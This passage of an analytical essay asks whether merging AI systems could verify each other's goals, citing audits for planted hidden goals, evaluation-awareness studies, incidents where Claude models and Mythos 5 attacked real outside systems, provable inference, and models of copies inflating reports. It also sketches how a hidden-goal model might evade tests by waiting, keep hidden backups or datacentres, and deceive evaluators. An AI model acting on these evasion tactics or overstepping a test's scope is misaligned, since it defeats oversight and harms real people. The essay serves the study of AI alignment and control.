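Critics of the idea that AI systems could easily merge object that AIs would gain little by reading each other's code, just as two people who distrusted each other would gain little by exchanging brain scans. A scan can show which parts of a brain are active, but nobody can tell from it whether the person will keep a promise. Similarly, the code that runs a modern AI system is fairly short and reveals little about what the system will do. Its behaviour comes mostly from a trained neural network, whose billions of weights no programmer chose.

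A network is easier to examine than a brain in some ways. Someone who has all its weights can copy it exactly, put the copy in thousands of imaginary situations, change one part and run it again. But having all the weights doesn't mean understanding the network. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has 400 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take almost 13,000 years and still wouldn't reveal what the model would do with a rival's army.

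Copies also need a safe place to run. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An AI testing a copy of a more capable rival would have to confine a system that might be trying to escape.

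The brain-scan objection is much weaker if an AI writes a short program to act on its behalf and shows the program to the other side, as players do in a program equilibrium. Researchers have tested how well AI systems read such programs and how well auditors can find a goal hidden in a network.

### Reading a short program

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the right answers.

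A strategy's name or a programmer's comment can reveal what the strategy does, so the models also saw versions without these clues. In the hardest version, random strings replaced every name in the code. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Original code | No comments or strategy names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
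| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The last three models reasoned step by step because they were prompted to, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do so by design. Without such a prompt, Qwen's score on the original code fell sharply, to 56.4 percent. The models made more mistakes about strategies that choose some moves at random.

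Scrambling the names barely affected the best models, so they must have been following the logic of the code. Even so, o4-mini got about one scrambled program in six wrong. Its score does not separate missed defectors from false alarms, which have different consequences in a merger.

The models could not run the programs, which made the test harder than a real inspection. But it was also much easier, because people wrote these strategies to play a game, whereas a cheat would write code designed to mislead its reader. Scrambling the names does not change the steps a program takes. The test would also have counted a program as cooperative if it cooperated for ten rounds and defected in the eleventh.

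All of these models are more than a year old. Newer ones would probably do better, since AI agents have already written most of Duclaux and colleagues' proofs, which is far harder than predicting ten moves of a short strategy.

### Writing programs to play each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, compete by writing programs. Each contest had ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds, each receiving the other's source code. Before writing its next program, an agent could study its opponent's last one and the results so far.

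Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive, including by writing misleading code. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes one, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

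The agents allowed to deceive gained little from it and did not score much higher than their opponents. All the agents generally did best when paired with those that had to play fair, which lost only a few points to the others. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, the fair agents mostly wrote defences against whatever their opponent's last program had done. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead.

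Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced where the opponent's code went inside each program and whether it affected any decisions. The programs used this code most in the first stage, and its use then fell sharply. The agents were still responding to each other, since only about 10 percent of later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous program. But they adapted when they rewrote their programs between stages, and the programs themselves relied more on the opponent's past moves.

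In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler. Many were versions of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat protects a player without reading any code because it can retaliate in the next round. A merger has no next round, so these contests are weak evidence of how useful readable code would be in one.

To find out which agents would spread in a large population, the researchers used a standard model of evolution. If xᵢ is the share of the population that follows instruction i, fᵢ is the average score of those agents and f̄ is the average score of everyone, then xᵢ changes at the rate

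xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Agents that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up with only fair agents or only deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that fair agents did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to write, while the Coin Game has no equally simple way to cooperate safely.

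The scores came from ten runs of each pairing, all with the same model, so agents based on another model might evolve differently. Kimi K2's training data also probably included a good deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which agents that could see each other's strategies and learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation.

Even a perfectly readable program binds its author only while the program stays in control, and these agents could replace their programs after every stage. Two merging AIs could let a short program hold their resources and release them on agreed conditions. But a program short enough to read could hardly run the factories and armies after the merger. The successor would probably be another trained network, and the two AIs would need to know its goals.

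### Searching a network for a hidden goal

Researchers can test whether auditors can discover a network's goals by planting one and asking them to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had a language model read documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, which are networks often used in training to score a language model's answers. One quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model would add chocolate even to recipes it didn't suit.

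Four teams investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had done. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

Access seems to help, but four teams is a very small sample. The fourth team lacked the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. The data may have been the bigger help, since it described the quirks in plain words. The successful teams searched the data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder separates the activity inside a network into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. An auditor can check which features are active when the model gives a suspicious answer.

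*AuditBench* (2026) extends the exercise to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which it does not disclose when asked directly. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools that looked inside the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, using a wide range of prompts written by other AI models. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

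These results are consistent if the successful teams in the 2025 audit benefited more from the training data than from the weights. *AuditBench* also found that hidden behaviours were easier to detect when models had learned them from documents rather than from examples. Training on documents that describe a behaviour may make a model better able to talk about it. A rival that wanted to hide a goal would avoid such documents, and could train its model to withstand an audit.

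Planted goals are also limited as evidence because researchers can count the audits that miss a goal only when they know the goal is there. The count leaves out any goals that arose by accident and escaped every audit, and any that a rival hid with one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors.

### Models that suspect a test

Questioning a model works only if it behaves during the test as it would at other times. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Models have improved much since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that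 the company's models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

This awareness would protect a model with a hidden goal. Suppose such a model misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is real, and that it mistakes a test for reality with probability m. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of n tests exposes it is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 1 percent, a hundred tests will expose the model 63 percent of the time, but if m is 0.1 percent, they will expose it less than 10 percent of the time. The model can make m smaller by waiting for stronger evidence that the situation is real. Waiting usually means passing up some real opportunities, but in a merger the model may need only one. It could behave well until it had verified that it controlled its rival's weapons, and a tester would find that control hard to fake.

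Some models have made the opposite mistake. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit the use of Anthropic's models for hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software or other products that the victims rely on.

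Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

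Mythos 5 often decided that it was in a simulation and attacked anyway, so the possibility that an opportunity is a trap may not make a model careful. Mythos 5's statements about an attack also did not reliably predict whether it would carry one out, which makes a model's own statements less useful to an inspector. They could mislead an inspector even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

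Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. This helps with models that misbehave during tests, but not with models that behave well because they recognise they are being tested.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

A developer examining its own models has advantages that a rival would lack. It chose the training data, keeps records of how the models behave and can run as many tests as it likes. Anthropic drew on all three to argue that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

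Anthropic argues in part that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive form of misalignment that it does not know about. Its reasons include its experience with earlier models, what it has learned from training processes designed to be adversarial, and the results of its alignment tests. It also argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment.

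METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

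The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

More access might have settled some of their doubts, but it does not always. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a much larger amount of confidential information to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A model's goals are probably harder to measure than the speed of research.

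An assurance based on limited capabilities also lasts only as long as the limits do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and prioritised poorly. Two superintelligences considering a merger could not reassure each other in this way, since each would want to merge partly because the other could destroy it.

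### Inspection by a rival

Even a developer with complete records can overlook something important. When Anthropic first looked for tests in which Claude had reached the real internet, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. While later collecting material to share with METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

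An AI facing a merger would see only the transcripts that its rival handed over. It would also have more reason than Anthropic to expect deception. Anthropic worries mainly about goals that emerged by accident, but a rival could have planted goals on purpose and tested them against the best available audits.

A simple calculation shows how much these suspicions matter. Suppose an audit detects 75 percent of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its own model has a hidden goal, and the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

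(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percent. If a rival starts by thinking the chance is 50 percent, the same clean audit reduces it only to 20 percent. In the earlier bargaining example, the stronger parent would merge only if its risk of losing everything was below 1 in 6, so 20 percent would be too high. If the rival had no training data to search and its audit detected only 25 percent of hidden goals, the remaining chance would be about 43 percent. The weaker parent, which could accept a risk of up to 1 in 4, would then refuse as well.

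Training a successor together would remove part of the rival's disadvantage, because both parents would know what data it had learned from. That knowledge seems to have helped the auditors in 2025. But the parents would then be in roughly the same position as Anthropic is with its own models, and METR did not think Anthropic could confidently rule out misalignment.

More capable AIs may become much better at interpreting networks, as Dai's argument for mergers roughly requires, but they may also become better at hiding goals. In the audits so far, people or AI agents searched models that other people trained, so the results provide little evidence about which ability would grow faster.

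### Proving which model is running

An inspector who has studied one network also needs to know that the other side is running that network. Conversation alone is poor evidence of this, because a different network can give equally good answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a cryptographic solution the company built with researchers from several other institutions.

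The party running the model first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties it to one exact set of weights. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that a model with those weights generated the reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights. The method is sound, meaning a false claim should have almost no chance of passing the check. It is also zero-knowledge, so the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

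Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, took up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. Producing proofs required about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

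The parties could save money by proving only a random sample of replies. Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as running the model normally, so proving one in a hundred would still raise the total computing bill by about 70 percent. Sampling would probably catch a party that always used a substitute model. But it would miss a substitute used for a single decisive order 99 times in 100, so the parties would need to demand proofs for every important decision.

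The software could also contain mistakes. The researchers used Lean to prove that the protocol works as they intend. Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the published paper, the protocol in Lean and the code people will run match exactly, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

FlashProve proves only where a reply came from, so a party could run the committed model openly and keep another one on computers that its rival does not know about. A model with a hidden goal would also pass every check, because the goal is in the committed weights. Two AIs could audit a network together, commit to its weights and then demand proof that nobody had replaced it. They could then be confident that they were still dealing with the network they had audited, but it might have a goal that the audit had missed.

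## Where the biological comparison misleads

On the day they merged, two AIs would mostly lack the conditions under which biological partners became reliable. *Buchnera* bacteria and aphids have stayed together for millions of years without inspecting each other, and two AIs might hope for the same kind of bond if audits cannot rule out a hidden goal in a partner's network.

### Many failures or a single attempt

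Biologists study the unions that survived. If only one partnership in a thousand lasts, they will still find stable unions everywhere among living species, but a new pair will have a 99.9 percent chance of failing. Laboratory evolution shows the failures as well. In Hammerschmidt and colleagues' experiment, hundreds of lines of bacteria failed, and copies of survivors replaced them. If two AIs handed everything they owned to a flawed successor, nobody would replace them.

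The AIs could first test merger designs on copies of themselves in simulation and discard the ones that failed. But even if a design succeeded in 100 independent trials, a failure rate of 3 percent would still be plausible, since a design with that rate would pass all 100 about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate of 0.3 percent with the same confidence would take about 1,000 trials.

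The trials would also have to resemble the real merger. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that people who breed increasingly complex AI systems will have to judge them by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Simulated mergers have the same weakness, especially if an AI can recognise the simulation. Natural selection, by contrast, acted on each strain of *Buchnera* under the conditions in which it lived.

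Unlike bacteria, AIs can foresee some failures and design against them. But this ability also means that a long run of successful mergers among earlier AIs might be weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Selection can build on a success only if offspring resemble their parents, and Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with them after a single generation.

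### Linked fitness and shared goals

Biologists often say that the members of a union have a common interest. Stencel (2026), in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, starts from the everyday meaning of the phrase, a goal that several parties share. For example, political groups that would benefit from the same law support each other over it, even if they disagree about everything else. For evolution, Stencel replaces the goal with inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of relatives. Members of a group have a common interest if a rise or fall in one member's inclusive fitness implies a change in the same direction for the others.

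Shared fate does not require the members of a union to want the same thing, or to want anything. AI systems can have either a shared fate or shared goals without the other. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI run in the same datacentre and neither can run anywhere else. A fire would destroy both, so their survival is fully linked, but they disagree about what to do with every piece of metal. Two paperclip AIs on different planets share a goal but do not need each other to survive. Each would accept its own destruction if the other could then make enough extra paperclips.

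A gene that gave up copies of itself for some other purpose would eventually disappear. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that genes have "interests" only because their future numbers depend on what they do. He thinks a language model in use has no such interests, because its future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

An AI merger can therefore advance an AI's goals even when it fails by the standard of biological fitness. When Scott Alexander's paperclip AI rewrites itself as part of a joint successor, it leaves no copies, so a biologist would give it a fitness of zero. But the merger serves its goal, which gets 60 percent of the weight in the new system's goals. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, by contrast, has left an enormous number of descendants, though none of them lives as it did.

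Shared fate might still restrain AIs indirectly. A system can pursue most goals more easily if it continues to exist or, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A paperclip AI that would be destroyed along with its partner therefore has a reason to protect the partner. Boudry considers this kind of argument weak and speculative when it is used to predict that intelligent systems will seek to preserve themselves or dominate others. Even if the argument is right, the AI has this reason to protect its partner only while its own survival is useful for its goal. An AI that had arranged for a second factory to go on making paperclips without it could let both partners be destroyed and still achieve its goal.

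### Copies with different instructions

Copies of one AI model have identical weights, much as the cells of a body have identical genes, but the copies can work against each other. For example, one company could use a copy to negotiate for a buyer while another uses a second copy to negotiate for the seller.

A skin cell passes on its genes through the body's eggs or sperm, but a negotiating AI gains nothing comparable when its copy wins the better price, unless its own goal includes the copy's success. Two copies told to make as many paperclips as possible would share a goal completely, as would two unrelated models given the same task, but two copies each told to maximise their own client's profit would not. Whether AIs share a goal in this sense depends on whether the goal is about the world in general or about the particular copy and the person it serves.

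Weights are also only part of what one AI system can pass to another. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small additions that adjust a model's behaviour). It cites an experimental agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Two copies of such an agent could start out the same and end up with different goals, so checking that their weights match would not confirm that their goals do. CliqueBot avoids this problem by comparing whole programs, including their instructions.

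It may be unclear what the members of an AI merger are. Boudry cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes systems made of dozens of models that start up on demand, do a brief task and stop, with "no persistent, unified entity" coordinating them. If two such systems merged, the members might be the models, the running copies or the companies that assembled the systems, and these could all have different goals.

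### Keeping a backup

Stencel divides common interest into two kinds according to whether the parts can leave. A cat's nerve cells have a common interest by necessity, since they can neither live alone nor join another cat. *Buchnera* and its aphid are in the same position, because neither can swap partners. When parts can leave, Stencel calls their common interest contingent. His example is *Bacteroides fragilis*, a gut bacterium that helps a mouse's immune system mature. It can reproduce only inside a host, but it survives in air for two or three days and can move to another mouse. With enough mice nearby, a strain that harmed its host and spread quickly might outcompete a helpful one.

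An AI that kept a backup of itself before merging would be more like the gut bacterium than like *Buchnera*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the union is worth 60 to each member. One member could gain 10 by diverting resources to a private project, but this would raise the chance of the union collapsing by 25 percentage points. If the member would lose the full 60 in a collapse, its expected loss from the project is 15, which is more than the gain, so it doesn't divert the resources. If it has a backup worth 40, it would lose only 20 in a collapse, so its expected loss is 5 and the project is worth doing.

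This example assumes that the backup would have computers to run on, but in a joint construction the successor ends up owning them. A backup from the day of the merger would also become outdated as the successor improved, just as *B. fragilis* has only a few days to find a new mouse. A hidden backup is therefore most dangerous early on, especially if its owner has also hidden a datacentre.

A backup can even make an honest AI more willing to merge, since it would lose less if the successor turned out to be flawed. The parents could let a third party guard the backups and release them only after a failure, but then they would have to trust the guard. Or they could agree to delete all backups, which would bring them closer to *Buchnera* and its aphid. But it would be hard to prove that no other copy exists, whereas an aphid that has lost the genes for living alone cannot have stored a spare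 set elsewhere.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

The comparison would be closer if AI systems were evolving by natural selection. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that systems able to do this may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs spread in an open environment and people lose control over which ones succeed. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. For example, parasites evolved in Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites of those parasites followed.

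Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders would stay in control. Farmers have bred cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to evade that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Nor does the danger depend on great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

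Boudry, a philosopher, replied that today's AI is domesticated and has not gone feral. He published a short version of the argument in the same journal in July and a longer one online. Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He also doesn't think that companies, hobbyists and criminals form an ecosystem because they all select AIs for their own purposes. Thousands of medieval farmers bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and this was still domestication. He adds that decades of selecting chess computers for skill have not made them harder to control.

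The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Boudry accepts that both breeding and blind selection meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. He and Simon Friederich had already accepted in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry finds it plausible that some will eventually escape, and he expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, in which neither side wins permanently.

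Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. The copying shows that AI can replicate, but evolution in the wild would also require escaped copies to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations. Rana and Singh propose judging each system by asking, "Can this system become a lineage?" Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, holds that AI models already meet the conditions for evolution because people copy them, alter them and reuse the ones that perform well. But it does not count this as a major transition yet, since growing complexity and reorganisation also happen in ordinary evolution.

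Boudry has the stronger argument about who does the selecting among present AI systems, though copying without permission has begun to weaken it. His reassurance depends on people controlling which AIs reproduce. It would not apply to a merged AI that owned everything its parents had owned, because that AI would make this decision itself.

### Rainey's three routes

Paul Rainey, whose laboratory ran the experiments on bacterial mats, has considered how humans and AI could join to form a new evolutionary individual, but he does not discuss AIs joining with each other. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he called unions of humans and AI "imminently realizable". In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he is more concerned with how to recognise one. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component from within itself, as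 humans have produced AI, and the component then becomes part of a larger individual. The paper does not predict that this will happen, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI systems influence how people live and reproduce but have no offspring of their own. In the second, AIs reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, which then form partnerships with humans, much as the ancestors of the complex cell did with each other. In the third, children receive AI systems derived from the ones their parents used. A family and its AI would then have descendants together, and selection could favour some combinations over others. A reliable rule for passing on the AI would be enough for this, without the AI entering anyone's genes.

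Current language models broadly fit the first route, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update a model, so it lasts and accumulates improvements, but it does not reproduce independently. Open Forum's commentary counts copying a model as replication, so the two accounts differ partly over whether copying by people counts as reproduction. Rainey expects the boundary between evolution and design to remain blurred.

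His description also reveals a gap in the analogy between AI mergers and biological unions. A merged AI that kept running and updating itself would persist without descent too. It would leave no offspring unions, so selection could not replace quarrelsome unions with harmonious ones. Without selection, its harmony would depend entirely on the arrangements its parents made at the founding and any repairs it made later.

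Rainey gives an example of how a union could start to have descendants. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and build a similar business. Market competition could then select among families of businesses. A merged AI could also found new branches by being copied, without recruiting anyone.

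### Conflict that starts after the merger

The biological comparison becomes much more useful once a merged AI makes copies of itself and the copies change. The cells of a Tasmanian devil begin with almost perfectly aligned interests. Yet a cell in one devil became cancerous, and its descendants now spread from animal to animal through bites. Examining the fertilised egg would not have revealed this cancer, because the changes that caused it came later. Likewise, two parent AIs could build a flawless successor whose copies come into conflict after the parents have shut down.

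Harris's mathematical model suggests how this could happen, although he had competition among AIs under human control in mind. In the model, each program designs its own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Let y_m be the number of copies of program m, f_m the resources that people allot to its descendants, and Q_nm the probability that m designs program n. In the next generation, the number of copies of n is

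y_n = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m

The symbol Σ_m means the sum of the contributions of all the parent programs. A program's long-run success depends on the whole line of successors it designs. Suppose program A leaves three copies, but each of its descendants leaves only one. Program B and all its descendants leave two each. After ten generations, A has three descendants and B has 1,024, even though A had more after the first generation.

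Harris proves that fitness need not rise over time in this model, because an AI might design worse successors. But fitness does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. He also shows that if deceiving the evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception.

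In a merged AI, the evaluator would be whatever part of the system decides which copies to keep running. Suppose some copies manage thumbtack factories, others manage paperclip factories, and all report how much they could achieve with more computers. An honest copy does work worth 10 and reports 10, while an altered copy does work worth 9 but reports 12. If the system rewards high reports, the altered copy will have more descendants even though it does less work. If copies in the thumbtack factories start exaggerating first, the union will gradually shift towards making thumbtacks, and the conflict that the parents settled will return.

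An altered copy needs only a small advantage to spread widely. If one altered copy in a million multiplies 10 percent faster than the others in each round of copying, its descendants will make up half of the total after about 145 rounds. The successor could limit this by replacing every copy with a fresh one from a checked original every 50 rounds, which would serve the same purpose as the single-cell bottleneck in animals. The altered line would then grow only about 117-fold before each reset, to roughly one copy in 8,500.

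Digital copying has an advantage over cell division because error checks can make accidental changes extremely rare. Most changes would come from learning and deliberate updates, which the successor could not ban without giving up the chance to improve. Resetting copies to the original erases what each has learned. If the successor saves the useful lessons, it may also save the trick of inflating reports. If an altered copy managed to change the original, the next reset would spread that change to every branch.

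Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that deception brings no advantage. Rana and Singh recommend recording each variant's ancestry and allowing only signed variants that someone can revoke. Both proposals are meant for human overseers, but a merged AI could use them on its own copies. They would work like policing in an insect colony, with the same risk that variants that evade detection leave the most descendants. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, so it cannot show what would happen if altered copies cooperated with one another or with the copies meant to check them.

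### Dependence without inspection

Mutual dependence might hold two AIs together even if neither could read the other's goals. In the experiment with the competing viruses f1 and IKe, the two stayed together because each carried a resistance gene that the other needed. AIs could deliberately arrange a similar dependence. One might run all the chip factories and the other all the power stations, so that neither could operate for long alone. Each would still have to check that its partner had no secret factories or power stations, but these are large and much harder to hide than a goal in a network.

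The arrangement works only while neither AI can replace what the other provides. Stencel observes that other microbes could do the work of *B. fragilis*, whereas nothing can replace most of a cat's nerve cells. Suppose one AI would gain 100 in total by seizing its partner's property, but would lose 10 for every month it went without the partner's contribution. If rebuilding that contribution takes 18 months, the AI would lose 180 and has good reason to stay. If better engineering cuts the time to 8 months, it would lose only 80, and betrayal becomes worthwhile. Aphids never learn to do the work of *Buchnera*, but an AI probably could learn its partner's job, so the partners would have to keep watching for this.

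Dependence also does little to protect a union from outsiders. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company ends the union of Agent-4 and Deep-1.

Partners that need each other may still not share control. If one AI could replace its partner in 8 months and the partner would need 18 to replace it, only the partner is firmly bound, and the first AI can demand better terms. Rainey points out that one founder of the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, although the cell still needs it. Rainey intends this as a warning to humans who join with AI, but a weaker AI that relied only on mutual dependence for protection could end up in the same position. Agreeing beforehand on the weights of the merged goal would protect it better, provided it could verify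 that the successor had that goal.

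## Where the political comparison misleads

Rulers are a closer comparison to AIs than bacteria are, because they could plan ahead and lie. But the methods they used to make promises believable relied on facts about people. A king had one body and a few children, and an heir took over when he died, whereas an AI can have thousands of copies and a developer that can change its goals.

### What an AI could pledge

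A hostage deters a breach only if the giver would mind losing the hostage. An AI that handed over a copy of itself could make another if the holder deleted it. It would lose almost nothing, so even a threat certain to be carried out would not deter a breach. An AI that cared about each copy for its own sake would be an exception, but its partner would have to take its word for that.

An AI could instead let its partner keep a copy of its weights as blackmail material. After a breach, the partner could search the copy for weaknesses or publish it so that every other rival could do the same. Schelling's prisoner gives his kidnapper a similar hold over him by confessing to a crime. But the partner can never convincingly return the weights, because it might have kept another copy. It could also exploit them without waiting for a breach. The AI, in turn, could weaken the pledge by retraining itself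 until the old weights revealed little about it.

Computer chips make a better pledge because software cannot duplicate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has 100 units of computing power and keeps 30 of them in its partner's datacentre. If the partner would seize them after nine breaches in ten, the AI would lose 27 units per breach on average, enough to deter a breach that would gain it 20. Until they are seized, the AI can keep using the chips, though the partner may be able to read whatever runs on them. The partner could also use seized chips itself, so it has a reason to falsely claim a breach.

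Copying an AI does not copy its money, so money can back an AI's promise if both sides trust a bank or court to pay it out. But an AI system cannot currently own money in its own name, so the pledged money would belong to a company or person, who might not care about the same breaches as the AI.

A pledge also has to stay out of the giver's reach if the giver breaks the agreement. An AI that cheated successfully in a merger would take everything its partner held, including the 30 units of computing power it had pledged. Pledges of chips and money could therefore work better for a limited agreement, such as a truce while two AIs build a successor, than for the final handover.

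### Punishing software that can copy itself

Enforcement is also difficult, since a program that can copy itself may survive punishment more easily than a person can. Suppose an AI has hidden 500 copies and the authorities have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The commenter who raised this problem with Dai added that AIs might have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict one another.

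An AI can survive without achieving its goal, though. A paperclip AI hiding on a stolen server makes no paperclips, so taking away its factories would still be a severe punishment. The threat would lose its force only if the surviving copy could rebuild quickly or also had hidden factories.

Dai replied that designers, or evolution, will be able to explore a much larger range of minds than biological evolution could. Some of these minds would be far better than people at coordinating, and designers would select for that ability because it is a competitive advantage. A critic objected that natural selection often favours those who take the benefits of cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure it was mutual.

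That answer makes the argument depend on verification again. If designers could not tell trustworthy AIs from good imitations, they would select for both, as Harris's model of deceptive AIs suggests.

### Heirs and retraining

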